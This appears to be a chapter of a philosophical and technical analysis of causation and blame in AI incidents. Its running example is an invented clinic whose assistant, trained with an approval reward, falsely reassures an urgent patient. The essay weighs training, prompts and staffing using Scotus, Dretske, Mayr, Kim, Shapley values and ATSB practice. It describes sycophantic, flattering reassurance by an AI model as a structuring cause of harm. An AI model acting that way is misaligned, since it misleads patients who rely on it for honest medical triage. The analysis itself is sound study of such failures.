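The weights, the instructions and the permissions have to act together to produce a reply. Without the weights there would be no reply, and different instructions would often produce a different one. If the clinic withdrew the assistant's permission to answer patients, the replies would stop at once. These three causes look more like Scotus's mind and object than like his hand and stick, since neither the weights nor the instructions get their power from the other. A tool such as a booking system is closer to the stick, because it acts only when the model calls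 it.

Organisational causes can be of either kind. The decision to bring the launch forward had been made by Saturday, and every manager who made it could then have left the company without changing the assistant's behaviour. The clinic's standing policy of having no nurses on duty at weekends is different because the clinic follows it again each weekend and can withdraw it on a Friday. Uber's practice of sending out test cars with one operator was like the clinic's policy, since the company could have gone back to two operators before any trip.

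So a remote cause can still be acting. A standing policy may be as many steps from the patient as the launch decision was, yet still affect what happens when she writes. A written policy may also have stopped having any effect, if the staff would carry on in the same way without it. One can find out by withdrawing the policy and seeing what changes.

#### What the sorting is good for

This sorting is most useful just after an incident, when somebody has to stop the harm and can only switch off a factor that is still acting. Changing how the company rewards its models or sets its launch dates won't help the patients who write that afternoon, but it may do more to protect those who use the next version. The sorting also helps readers question a company's claim that it has removed the cause of a failure. If the cause was a training reward, the model that did the harm may still be running with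 the same weights.

The sorting does not show which cause was strongest. O is finished by Saturday, yet its absence from the start would have prevented the most harm. The sorting also does not settle who is to blame. A poisoner who leaves the country before the victim drinks is still guilty of murder, even though the poisoner is no longer acting when the death occurs.

Aquinas's example of the limp needs similar care. A clinic might say that it supplied a useful service and blame the model for the crookedness, while the developer might say that it supplied a capable model and blame the clinic's instructions. Each would be treating the other's part as the bent leg. But the clinic chose the model and wrote the instructions, and the developer chose the reward, so each has to answer the question about the blunt saw. The approval reward may even have worked properly. If it taught the model to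 please users, as it was meant to, the harm was more like the damage that a good fire does to water.

#### Where the analogy fails

Scotus ranked essentially ordered causes by perfection, but the causes in the clinic have no such ranking. The weights are not a more perfect cause than the instructions, nor is a manager a more perfect cause than a nurse. His argument that there must be a first cause doesn't carry over either. Investigators of an AI incident will always find earlier causes, and the marks don't show that one of them must be the first.

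The *Liber*'s proposition is also a poor guide here. The model's early training is a remote, broad and lasting cause, but it made every reply possible, so it doesn't explain why the assistant reassured this patient and not another.

Two of the clinic's four factors, P and N, are absences, and an absence can't act together with anything. In a chapter translated in *Of God and His Creatures*, Aquinas notes that an agent acts by the power it has, not by the power it lacks. His account of defects therefore suits P and N better than Scotus's marks do. He defined an evil as the lack of a good that a thing ought to have, so a missing instruction counts only if it should have been there. This resembles Halpern's appeal to what normally happens. In the table, P and N "ending" means that the instruction and the nurse arrive.

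Chance also enters at a different place. Later in the *Ordinatio*, Duns Scotus argued that a second cause acts only insofar as the first cause moves it, so if the first acted by necessity, everything else would happen by necessity. Since some things could have turned out otherwise, he inferred that the first cause acts freely. In the clinic, chance enters near the end, when the program picks each word of the reply. So if the assistant failed on Saturday but not on Sunday, an investigator has no reason yet to think that anyone changed something overnight.

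## How one cause depends on another: modern accounts

Scotus's marks sort causes by whether they must act together. They don't explain why the patient's message led to reassurance rather than a referral, or whether the assistant's tendency to agree did anything that its activations had not already done. Modern writers have dealt with questions like these, mostly in work on minds and animals.

### Triggering and structuring causes

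In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is one that the effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause makes that trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. With a thermostat, a drop in temperature explains why the heating came on just now, and the wiring explains why a drop in temperature turns on the heating and not the lights.

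In the clinic, the patient's message was the trigger. The approval reward and the missing instruction were structuring causes, because they explain why a message like hers led to reassurance. The message and the reward explain different things, so establishing one as a cause does not weaken the case for the other.

Replays can show whether a factor works as a structuring cause. Earlier replays assumed that this patient's message was as risky as the average one. Suppose instead that half of urgent patients add a remark like "it can surely wait", and that false reassurance occurs at these invented rates when the instruction is missing:

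| | Message with the remark | Message without it | Difference the remark makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the approval reward | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Model trained without it | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The rows average 0.30 and 0.12, as in the clinic's original table. The approval reward makes the remark matter six times as much, as we would expect of a structuring cause.

The missing nurse review structured only the next step, from reply to harm, so the investigator has to say which step a factor structured.

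A structuring cause can also be recent. In the Grok incident of July 2025, users' posts triggered the replies as they always had, but the restored instructions changed what those posts led to. An engineer who asked "what changed?" would have found a structuring cause. At the clinic, nothing had changed by Saturday except the incoming messages, so an engineer asking the same question would have identified the patient as the cause.

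*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism of Dretske's 1988 account of mental states. Critics said that he had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not what the state contributes on each occasion. Similarly, investigators who show that approval rewards make models give in to such remarks have explained a pattern, but they must still ask whether this patient would have been falsely reassured without the reward. With the rates above, the probability that her false reassurance depended on the reward is (0.42 − 0.14) ÷ 0.42, or 0.67. That is just over the ATSB's threshold, whereas the average for all urgent patients, 0.60, was below it.

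### Proximate and ultimate causes in biology

The biologist Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes, which he called "equally legitimate":

- The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from its surroundings. The screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays.
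- The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate.
- A mass of cold air arrived that day.

Mayr called the last two causes proximate and the first two ultimate. Proximate causes govern how an individual responds to its immediate surroundings, while ultimate causes explain how its species came to respond that way. The threat of starvation is an ultimate cause because, over thousands of generations, natural selection favoured birds that left in time.

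He thought biologists had often argued about "the cause" of something when one side meant the proximate cause and the other meant the ultimate cause. He quoted an older author, Loeb, who had contrasted two explanations of why tadpoles grow legs. Earlier writers had called the legs an adaptation to life on land, but an experimenter had since made even the youngest tadpoles grow them by feeding them thyroid gland. Both explanations can be right, because the tadpole's response to the gland evolved.

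Mayr's distinction doesn't match Dretske's. The cold air triggered the flight and the shortening days prepared the bird for it, but Mayr counts both as proximate causes. In the clinic case, the approval reward is the closest thing to an ultimate cause, because training strengthened whatever tendencies had won approval. The missing instruction also structured the reply, but its omission wasn't the result of earlier versions doing better without it.

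Training also differs from evolution in that a developer chooses a reward and can be asked why, whereas Mayr insisted that natural selection has no purpose.

### Feedback from near causes to remote ones

In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) agree with Mayr that proximate and ultimate explanations are not rivals. But they reject the conclusion many biologists have drawn from him, that proximate processes have no place in an ultimate explanation.

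Migration suited Mayr's purpose because birds don't change the seasons by flying south. The peacock's tail, by contrast, evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, and those preferences evolved along with the tails. A peahen's choice of mate is a proximate process, shaped partly by her own experience, but it is also part of the selection that explains the next generation's tails. Similarly, earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil affects which worms do well. Laland and colleagues would treat such feedback as the normal case and one-way causation as the special case in which the feedback is too small to matter.

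One generation's behaviour changes the conditions for the next, so no effect has to come before its cause. A developer creates the same kind of loop when it trains each version of a model on users' reactions to the previous version. OpenAI's reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be part of such a loop, and so could its later training on model answers that mentioned goblins.

A variant of the clinic example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developer updates the model regularly, using patients' ratings of the current version's replies, and the rate of false reassurance changes as follows:

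next rate = 0.12 + *k* × current rate

Here *k* is the strength of the feedback. If *k* is 0, the rate is always 0.12, and causation runs one way. If *k* is 0.6, a model that starts at 0.12 goes to 0.19, 0.24 and 0.26 in its first three updates and approaches 0.30. If the developer replaced a model that had reached 0.30 with one at 0.12, it would lose most of the improvement within three updates unless it also stopped training on the ratings. In this variant, the replies are near causes of harm to today's patients and remote causes of harm to later ones. An investigator who recorded only that the reward shaped the replies would miss the replies' role in the later harm.

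Real feedback may not follow such a simple formula, and its strength is hard to measure. It could also work in the opposite direction if patients who had been harmed began to rate agreeable answers lower.

### The exclusion argument

Triggers and structures, like proximate and ultimate causes, occur at different places in a causal history. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different problem, about two descriptions of what is happening at one time. His target was the view that mental states depend on the brain without being identical to brain states, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls his argument the leading objection to it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give a simplified version. Applied to a monkey that reaches for a piece of fruit, it has four premises:

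1. The monkey's intention is not identical to any particular pattern of firing neurons, because different patterns could amount to the same intention.
2. The intention cannot differ unless something physical differs too. Philosophers say that it "supervenes" on the physical state.
3. The movement of the arm has a sufficient physical cause, which is the pattern of firing that amounts to the intention on this occasion.
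4. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect. This is the exclusion principle.

So the intention does not cause the movement. Durandus had similarly objected that if God and the fire are both supposed to cause the same burning, one of them must be unnecessary.

The argument is easy to adapt to the clinic. The activations, together with the random seed, fixed the words of the reply. On that occasion the model's tendency to agree consisted in those activations, so the tendency seems to have had no further effect on the reply. If this were right, sycophancy would never cause an incident. But the same argument would also rule out activations as causes, since voltages in computer chips realise them. Anyone who uses it to prefer activations to tendencies needs a reason for not preferring voltages to activations.

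### Proportionality

One reply rejects the fourth premise. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. *Proportionality* (2021) explains that Yablo held that red caused the peck and scarlet did not, or at least that red is the better answer. Scarlet was enough to make her peck, but naming it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other red. A proportional cause is specific enough to account for the effect without irrelevant detail.

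List and Menzies turn this idea into two conditions. A factor makes the difference to an effect if the effect occurs in every relevantly similar situation with the factor, and in none without it. In their example, a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because 200 mg would also have worked.

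On this account, the higher-level cause can exclude the lower-level one, the reverse of Kim's conclusion. In Sophie's case, the redness excludes the scarlet because another shade of red would have had the same effect. If she had learned to peck only at scarlet, the scarlet rather than the redness would have made the difference. In some systems both count as causes, because the higher-level state reliably produces the effect in the most similar situations, but even a slight change in how it is realised would remove the effect. Which description names the cause therefore depends on the particular system, and no general principle can settle it in advance.

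List and Menzies apply this to experiments in which researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' brains. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many sequences of firing can produce the same average. If another sequence would have carried the same intention and led to the same movement, the intention, rather than the exact sequence, made the difference.

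#### Objections

List and Menzies report Kim's reply that by causation he meant producing an effect, a stronger relation than making a difference to it. They answer that nobody has explained this relation clearly, and that being sufficient for a result is not the same as causing it. For example, a man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't the reason. Kim could still hold that production is something more than sufficiency. Either way, difference-making is more useful to an investigator who wants to know what to change.

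A more practical difficulty is choosing which situations count as "relevantly similar". Scarlet made no difference if the alternative to the scarlet target was a crimson one, but it did if the only alternative was green. The investigator therefore has to specify the alternative first, as with any contrastive explanation. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two further objections to their theory and questions whether they have shown that the exclusion principle is false for difference-making.

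Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that criteria like these may recommend explanations so high-level that they are "virtually vacuous". For example, "The target had a colour that makes Sophie peck" meets both conditions perfectly but explains nothing. "The assistant was disposed to tell her that she could wait" is vacuous in the same way.

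### "These activations" or "its tendency to agree"

To choose between the two explanations of the clinic's reply, the investigator first has to decide how precisely to describe the reply. The exact activations may be the right explanation of why the assistant wrote exactly those words. But the patient waited because the assistant told her she could, and thousands of other wordings would have had the same result. The tendency is therefore the more promising explanation of the harm.

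Two experiments would test it. The investigator could reword the message without changing its meaning, which changes many of the activations, and see whether false reassurance stays about as common. The investigator could also weaken the tendency, for example with a steering vector, and see whether false reassurance becomes rarer. List and Menzies's conditions assume that a cause always has its effect, so for a language model the investigator has to compare rates. If the rate stayed near 0.42 across the rewordings and fell to 0.14 when the tendency was weaker, the tendency would correspond to the red and the exact activations to the scarlet.

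To avoid a circular argument, the investigator should measure the tendency in conversations other than the one under investigation. The tendency must also act as a single cause. The philosopher Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, requires that changing a higher-level cause have the same effect, or nearly the same, however the change is produced at the lower level. The temperature of a gas meets this requirement because, once it is fixed, the movements of individual molecules make almost no further difference to the pressure.

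A model's "tendency to agree" might be too broad to qualify. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions responded differently to steering in a Llama model. In a model like that, "we reduced its tendency to agree" could describe two changes with different effects on patients. The investigator should then name the narrower tendency, perhaps accepting a user's own judgement of how serious her symptoms are.

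### Stability and specificity

Two causes can both pass the but-for test and still differ in how far their relation to the effect holds in other circumstances. Woodward calls this stability. List and Menzies retell two examples from the philosopher David Lewis. In the first, shooting somebody at point-blank range would kill them in almost any circumstances. In the second, Lewis writes a recommendation that wins one person a job. The person who would otherwise have got it moves to another city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived and so would never have died. Yet hardly anyone would say that the letter caused their deaths, because countless small changes along the way would have broken the connection. The train driver who arrived ten minutes late is a similar case, since with a delay of nine minutes the train might not have hit the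 bus.

In the clinic, the effect of the approval reward is unstable because it is far smaller when the instruction is present. The effect of nurse review is stable because review prevents the same share of harms in every row of the clinic's table. A finding about nurse review is therefore more likely to hold for a clinic with a different model or different instructions, if its nurses are as good.

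Specificity concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, takes up Woodward's suggestion that specificity can help distinguish permissive from instructive causes in biology. Biologists call a cause permissive if it lets a process go ahead without determining the details. For example, the presence of one protein can set off the growth of a whole body part. An instructive cause can vary in many ways, and its effect changes correspondingly.

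The assistant's permission to answer patients is a permissive cause, because withdrawing it stops the good answers as well as the bad ones. The system prompt is more instructive, because the clinic can use it to direct patients with chest pain to an ambulance and those with abdominal pain to a nurse, without referring patients who ask about opening hours. A cause can also be "specific" in the sense of having few other effects, and the prompt is more specific than the reward in this sense too. Adding the missing line would change only this clinic's conversations, whereas retraining the model could change its replies to every customer.

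### Two problems called "different levels"

Causes "at different levels" may just be at different distances from the harm, as the early launch, the missing instruction and the reply are. A report can list all three without counting any cause twice. The activations and the tendency they realised on Saturday are the same process described in two ways, so a report can mention both but should count them as one cause.

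List and Menzies point out that in a case of overdetermination, such as a firing squad, we can ask whether the victim would have died if one member had not fired, because the shots are independent. We can't sensibly ask what the pigeon would have done if the target had been scarlet but not red. The missing instruction and the approval reward are two causes, like the shots, because an investigator can supply the instruction while leaving the reward's effect on the weights in place. The model's activations and the tendency they amounted to can't be separated in this way, because nobody can remove the tendency while keeping all of the activations exactly as they were.

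Double counting can distort a finding. Suppose a report lists the model's agreeableness, the activation pattern behind it and the missing instruction as three causes. By that count, two thirds of the causes lie in the model, but the first two describe the same cause, so the share is half. Listing both "the developer's training" and "the approval reward" creates a similar problem, because the reward is part of the training.

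Organisational causes are harder to classify. "A culture of rushing" may be only a summary of the decision to launch early, and so not a separate cause, or it may be an ongoing pressure that led to that decision. To treat it as a separate cause, the investigator needs evidence of it from elsewhere, such as other projects that the same managers rushed. The NTSB had this kind of evidence for Uber's poor safety culture from the missing drug tests.

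A property of a whole system can also affect one of its parts without double counting. Woodward's example is the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which affects the channels within that membrane. Similarly, the total number of conversations at the clinic could slow a nurse's review of one of them. The total and the speed of that review are different quantities, and the clinic could change the total by taking on fewer patients, or the speed by giving that nurse more time.

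## Ranking causes that lie at different levels

After an incident, people usually ask for the main cause. If the clinic's director asked for it, she could mean the factor whose removal would have lowered this patient's risk the most, or the factor behind the largest share of the harm. She could also mean the factor whose repair would protect the most patients in future, or the one someone deserves the most blame for. Under the clinic's invented rates, these questions have different answers, and the question about shares has no single answer.

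### Effects that add up to more than the whole

The Saturday patient's risk of harm was 0.30. Keeping the original launch date (O) would have lowered it by 0.296, restoring nurse review (N) by 0.27, adding the missing instruction (P) by 0.26, and removing the approval reward from training (T) by 0.18. The most remote cause, O, ranks first, as a reader of the *Liber de causis* might expect, but only because it worked through both P and N.

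These reductions can't be shares of the harm, because the figures for T, P and N add up to 0.71, more than twice the risk that could be removed. Some harms happen only when all three factors are present. Removing any one factor would prevent those harms, so adding up the reductions counts them three times.

Adding each factor on its own to a clinic with none of the three accounts for far too little of the increase in risk. The risk in such a clinic is 0.002. T alone raises it by 0.002, P alone by 0.010 and N alone by 0.018. These increases sum to 0.030, about a tenth of the 0.298 increase when all three factors are present.

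Epidemiologists have the same problem when they calculate how much of a disease would disappear if nobody had been exposed to a particular risk. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the percentages for several exposures can add up to more than 100. Its remedy is to give weights to kinds of "causal pies", which are combinations of factors that together produce the disease, and these weights do add up to 100 per cent. Simple subtraction does something similar for the clinic:

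| Factors | Extra harms per 1,000 urgent conversations that appear only with this combination |
|---|---|
| T alone | 2 |
| P alone | 10 |
| N alone | 18 |
| T and P | 16 |
| T and N | 18 |
| P and N | 90 |
| T, P and N | 144 |
| Total | 298 |

For example, T and P together raise the number of harms from 2 to 30. Of those 28 extra harms, T alone would add 2, P alone would add 10, and the other 16 come from the combination. Only 30 of the 298 extra harms come from factors acting alone.

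### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much each contributed to a single event. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks. But when one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick can't tell us who built more of the wall. The clinic's 144 harms from all three factors are like the second wall, so we shouldn't expect to divide them among the factors.

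In 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed from which cause made the greater difference. In the clinic, the missing nurse made a greater difference to the patient's risk than the approval reward did, even though the 144 harms can't be split between them.

Scientists often try to avoid this difficulty by asking what explains the variation among many cases. Suppose many clinics have no nurse review. Half use a model trained with the approval reward and half use a model trained without it, and half of the clinics in each group lack the instruction. A standard analysis of variance measures how far the clinics' harm rates spread around their average. It would attribute about a fifth of that variation to training, two thirds to the instruction and the rest to their interaction.

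If every clinic then switched to the model trained with the reward, training would explain none of the variation, because it would no longer vary. Yet the reward would still add 180 harms per 1,000 conversations wherever the instruction was missing. The total variation would rise by nearly 40 per cent even with one source removed, because the instruction matters more with that model. Lewontin described the same effect with genes and environments, and concluded that such an analysis describes one population at one time and can't predict the effect of a change. Northcott extends this critique and argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength.

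### Averaging over every order

There is nevertheless a rule that always divides a joint result into shares that add up. It comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticise its use for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, but the rule itself is simple. Add the factors one at a time, note how much each raises the total, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average:

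share of factor *i* = (1/*n*!) × sum over all orders of [*v*(earlier factors and *i*) − *v*(earlier factors)]

Here *n* is the number of factors, *n*! is the number of possible orders, and *v* gives the result for any set of factors. For the clinic, *v* is the number of harms per 1,000 urgent conversations. It is 2 with no factors present and 300 with all three.

| Order of adding | Harms added by T | Harms added by P | Harms added by N |
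|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, N | 2 | 26 | 270 |
| T, N, P | 2 | 260 | 36 |
| P, T, N | 18 | 10 | 270 |
| P, N, T | 180 | 10 | 108 |
| N, T, P | 20 | 260 | 18 |
| N, P, T | 180 | 100 | 18 |
| Average | 67 | 111 | 120 |
| Share of 298 | 22.5% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

The rule gives nothing to a factor that never adds anything, and equal shares to two factors that always add the same amount. If an investigator counts two kinds of harm separately, a factor's shares of each add up to its share of the combined harm. Kumar and colleagues note that no other way of dividing the whole has all three properties.

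The rule's averages split every joint effect equally among the factors involved. The rule assigns T its own 2 harms, half of the 16 it shares with P, half of the 18 it shares with N, and a third of the 144 that need all three factors, for a total of 2 + 8 + 9 + 48 = 67. Equal splitting is a reasonable convention when nobody has a better idea, but nothing in the clinic's records shows that a third is the right fraction.

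One could instead choose a single order. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) proposes dividing the total among risk factors according to a sequence. Training gets 0.7 per cent of the clinic's harm with the order T, P, N and 60.4 per cent with the order N, P, T. A sequence is easiest to defend where each cause leads to the next, but T and P are parallel causes, so the causal pathway doesn't settle which should come first.

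### A different list of causes

The clinic's managers might object that P and N were not separate decisions, since both followed from the early launch. An investigator who agreed would replace them with O and rank only T and O. If T comes first, it adds 2 harms and O adds 296. If O comes first, it adds 118 and T adds 180. T's average is (2 + 180) ÷ 2, or 91, and O's is (118 + 296) ÷ 2, or 207.

| List of causes | Developer's share | Clinic's share |
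|---|---|---|
| T, P and N | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| T and O | 30.5% | 69.5% |

Training's share has risen by 8 points although the facts have not changed. Both lists are accurate and explain the same 298 harms. T now shares the largest joint effect with one other cause instead of two, so it gets half of the 144 harms rather than a third. If a court used these shares to divide damages of $1 million, the choice of list would move about $80,000 between the developer and the clinic, so the developer would want the clinic's failings listed separately and the clinic would want them merged.

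Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in machine learning. They consider a model with three inputs, two of which are always equal. The third input's score depends on whether an auditor counts those two as one input or two, although the model's predictions stay the same. They also discuss a proposal to fix this by allowing only orders in which causes come before their effects. O would then always come before P and N. Once O is present, adding P and N changes nothing, so both would get zero.

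This remedy prevents double counting when O, P and N are all on the list. But it assigns no share of the harm to the lack of a nurse, even though a nurse would probably have prevented it. An investigator would also have to know that the early launch led to both failings, and the shares would change if the old roster turned out to have no weekend nurses either. Kumar and colleagues consider this need for prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

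Another possible remedy is to measure each factor by how many times it multiplies the risk. Nurse review cuts harm tenfold regardless of the other factors, so on this scale N no longer interacts with T or P. Averaging the logarithms of the multiples gives T about 16 per cent, P 38 and N 46, and T's share stays at 16 per cent when O replaces P and N. That is an advantage, though it depends on the pattern of these particular rates. The disadvantage is that this scale treats a drop from 300 harms to 30 as equal to a drop from 30 to 3, which is hard to accept when each harm is an injured patient.

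A percentage of blame calculated in any of these ways therefore depends on a list of causes, a scale and a rule for splitting joint effects, none of which is a fact about the incident. It also depends on what the investigator imagines in place of each factor. The rates are more informative than the percentage because a reader can use them to work out the effect of any repair.

### Ranking by the harm a repair would prevent

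Ranking causes by prevention has a clearer meaning, but the ranking depends on how many places have the same fault. Suppose 200 clinics use the model, each with 1,000 urgent conversations, and only the clinic in the example has dropped its safeguards. Each of the other clinics has 4 harms with the approval reward and would have 2 without it.

| Repair | Harms prevented at this clinic | Harms prevented at the other 199 | Total |
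|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the approval reward (T) | 180 | 398 | 578 |
| Reverse the effects of the early launch (O) | 296 | 0 | 296 |
| Restore nurse review (N) | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Add the missing instruction (P) | 260 | 0 | 260 |

The approval reward ranks first here, although it ranked last when the question was about one patient. It does very little harm at a careful clinic, but 2 harms at each of 199 clinics make 398. The top two repairs in the table would prevent the same number of harms if 59 clinics used the model. If more clinics used it, retraining would prevent more.

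The ranking also changes as people make repairs. Once the developer has retrained the model, reversing the effects of the early launch prevents only another 118 harms. Retraining prevents about twice as many harms as reversing those effects, so it would do more good for the money only if it cost less than about twice as much. Even if it cost more than that, the developer might prefer retraining if other clinics seemed likely to drop their safeguards, because the reward does ninety times as much harm at a clinic that has dropped both safeguards.

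### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to measure responsibility for a single event without dividing it into shares. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each of the 11 voters helped to cause the victory, but none of them seems as responsible as a voter in a 6–5 win. They define the degree of responsibility as

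1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. In the 6–5 election, any of the winner's six voters could have reversed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would first have to change their votes, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. A factor that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

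The degrees don't add up to 1, and Chockler and Halpern don't intend them to. They measure how much backup there was for each cause. This is useful to an engineer, since a component with a degree of 1 for some outcome had no backup. The degrees are less useful for ranking. If a patient would have escaped harm had any one of T, P and N been absent, all three have a degree of 1.

The degree also depends on how the investigator models the event. In the variant of the clinic example with a telephone advice line, the patient never called, and the investigator may hold that fact fixed while removing the assistant's reply. Nothing else has to change, so the reply has a degree of 1. But someone might refuse to consider a case in which she gets no reassurance and still doesn't call. Then the advice line's answer would also have to change before the harm depended on the reply, which lowers the reply's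 degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach both results for a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed to them. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows whose. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

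Suppose the clinic's managers thought there was a 2 per cent chance that launching early would harm a patient in this way. If their decision would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for that harm, their degree of blame is 0.02. But a competent manager might have asked how often nurses had to correct the assistant during its trial, and then put the chance at 60 per cent. Using that estimate, the managers' degree of blame is 0.60. The formula doesn't settle which estimate should count. Chockler and Halpern point out that lawyers argue about this question, since a doctor may have been unaware of a drug's danger and yet have had a duty to check.

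Chockler and Halpern also leave out the person's intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter to moral blame. A clinic that launched early to replace a more dangerous telephone service would get the same degree of blame as one that launched early to save money.

### How people choose "the" cause

People seldom do such calculations before naming a cause, and tend instead to pick whatever was unusual. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) cites the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that people imagining a different outcome more readily change an event's exceptional features than its routine ones. The article also applies Halpern's idea of defaults to a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in somebody's coffee, although the assassin has already decided not to use the poison. The antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of the person's survival, because people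 don't normally poison coffee.

An action can seem more like a cause if it breaks a rule, just as it can if it is unusual. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, reported in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), participants read about a receptionist whose desk ran out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each took one. Only administrative assistants were allowed to take pens. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had.

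In Lagnado and Channon's *Judgments of Cause and Blame*, from the same year, participants considered sequences of events that ended badly. They rated deliberate actions as more of a cause than accidents or physical events, and later events as more of a cause than earlier ones.

If these tendencies carry over to AI incidents, people will overlook training choices that are common throughout the industry. All 200 clinics use the same model, so the approval reward is normal and the early launch is the exception. Most people would probably name the launch as the cause, although removing the reward would prevent nearly twice as much harm. The reward would also be easy to overlook because it came early in the sequence and nobody meant it to mislead patients.

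#### Drivers and automated cars

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a study that Awad and colleagues published in 2020, examined how people divide blame when a person and a machine share the driving. Participants judged descriptions of fatal crashes in which one driver controlled the car and a second could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human, but they blamed both drivers about equally if both were human or both were machines. When the main driver had done nothing wrong and the second caused the crash by stepping in, participants blamed the second driver more.

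*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) found the opposite bias. Its participants blamed the machine more than the human in every type of accident, regardless of which was the main driver. Results this far apart make it unwise to predict how the public will judge a particular crash.

The 2021 study also suggests that if people heavily blame a safety system for stepping in wrongly, its manufacturer may make it more passive, so that it fails by doing nothing instead. The clinic's developer would face a similar temptation if people blamed an assistant more for sending a healthy patient to hospital than for reassuring a sick one.

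Neither study compared a developer with a company that deploys its product, which is the choice in most AI incidents. The clinic and the developer are both organisations, so a bias for or against machines wouldn't by itself favour either of them.

### Why the ATSB refuses to rank causes

The ATSB doesn't rank contributing factors, partly because it considers choosing the "most important" one a value judgement that depends on what somebody wants from the investigation. It also warns that parties with money or reputations at stake may favour factors that aren't connected to them. It quotes the safety researcher Dekker, who says such choices can be "driven more by socio-political and organizational pressures" than by the evidence in the wreckage.

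The obvious ranking rules don't help either. Listing the factors closest to the accident first usually means starting with the mistakes of pilots or drivers, and starting with the highest organisational level would be just as one-sided. The ATSB also expects readers to blame whichever factor is listed first. It cites the pressure on the NTSB, which has to name a "probable cause", as the NTSB later did for the Tempe crash.

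The ATSB defends its policy with the example of a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a runway in Bangkok. Young and colleagues complained that the accident report gave too little weight to the captain's decision to cancel a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away), which they considered the most critical event. The ATSB replied that the decision was one of five crew actions that contributed, and that without any one of them the accident would probably not have happened. Investigators found no factors that explained the captain's decision, but they traced the other four actions to conditions in the airline that might cause further accidents. Most of the resulting safety improvements came from those four.

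The report could explain the most unusual decision in an accident well without declaring it the main cause. That would address critics' fair objection that such a decision deserves a full discussion even if nobody can prevent the next one like it.

The ATSB uses the phrase "most important" only for the hazards that pose the greatest future risk. It also considers whether the organisation could feasibly fix them. Without such priorities, an investigation can produce more recommendations than anyone could carry out.

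Ranking by future risk needs judgement too. The figure of 578 harms for the approval reward depends on the assumption that the other 199 clinics kept their safeguards. But the investigator can check that assumption by asking the clinics, whereas no inquiry could establish that a third is the right share of a joint effect. The ATSB's policy therefore seems right for anyone whose aim is prevention.

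### The jury's percentages in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A court that divides damages between two parties must rank the causes. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went past a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

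In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The verdict against Tesla came to about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Ifeng's *Model S self-driving causes bystander's death* (2026, in Chinese), which relays a report by the car site Electrek.

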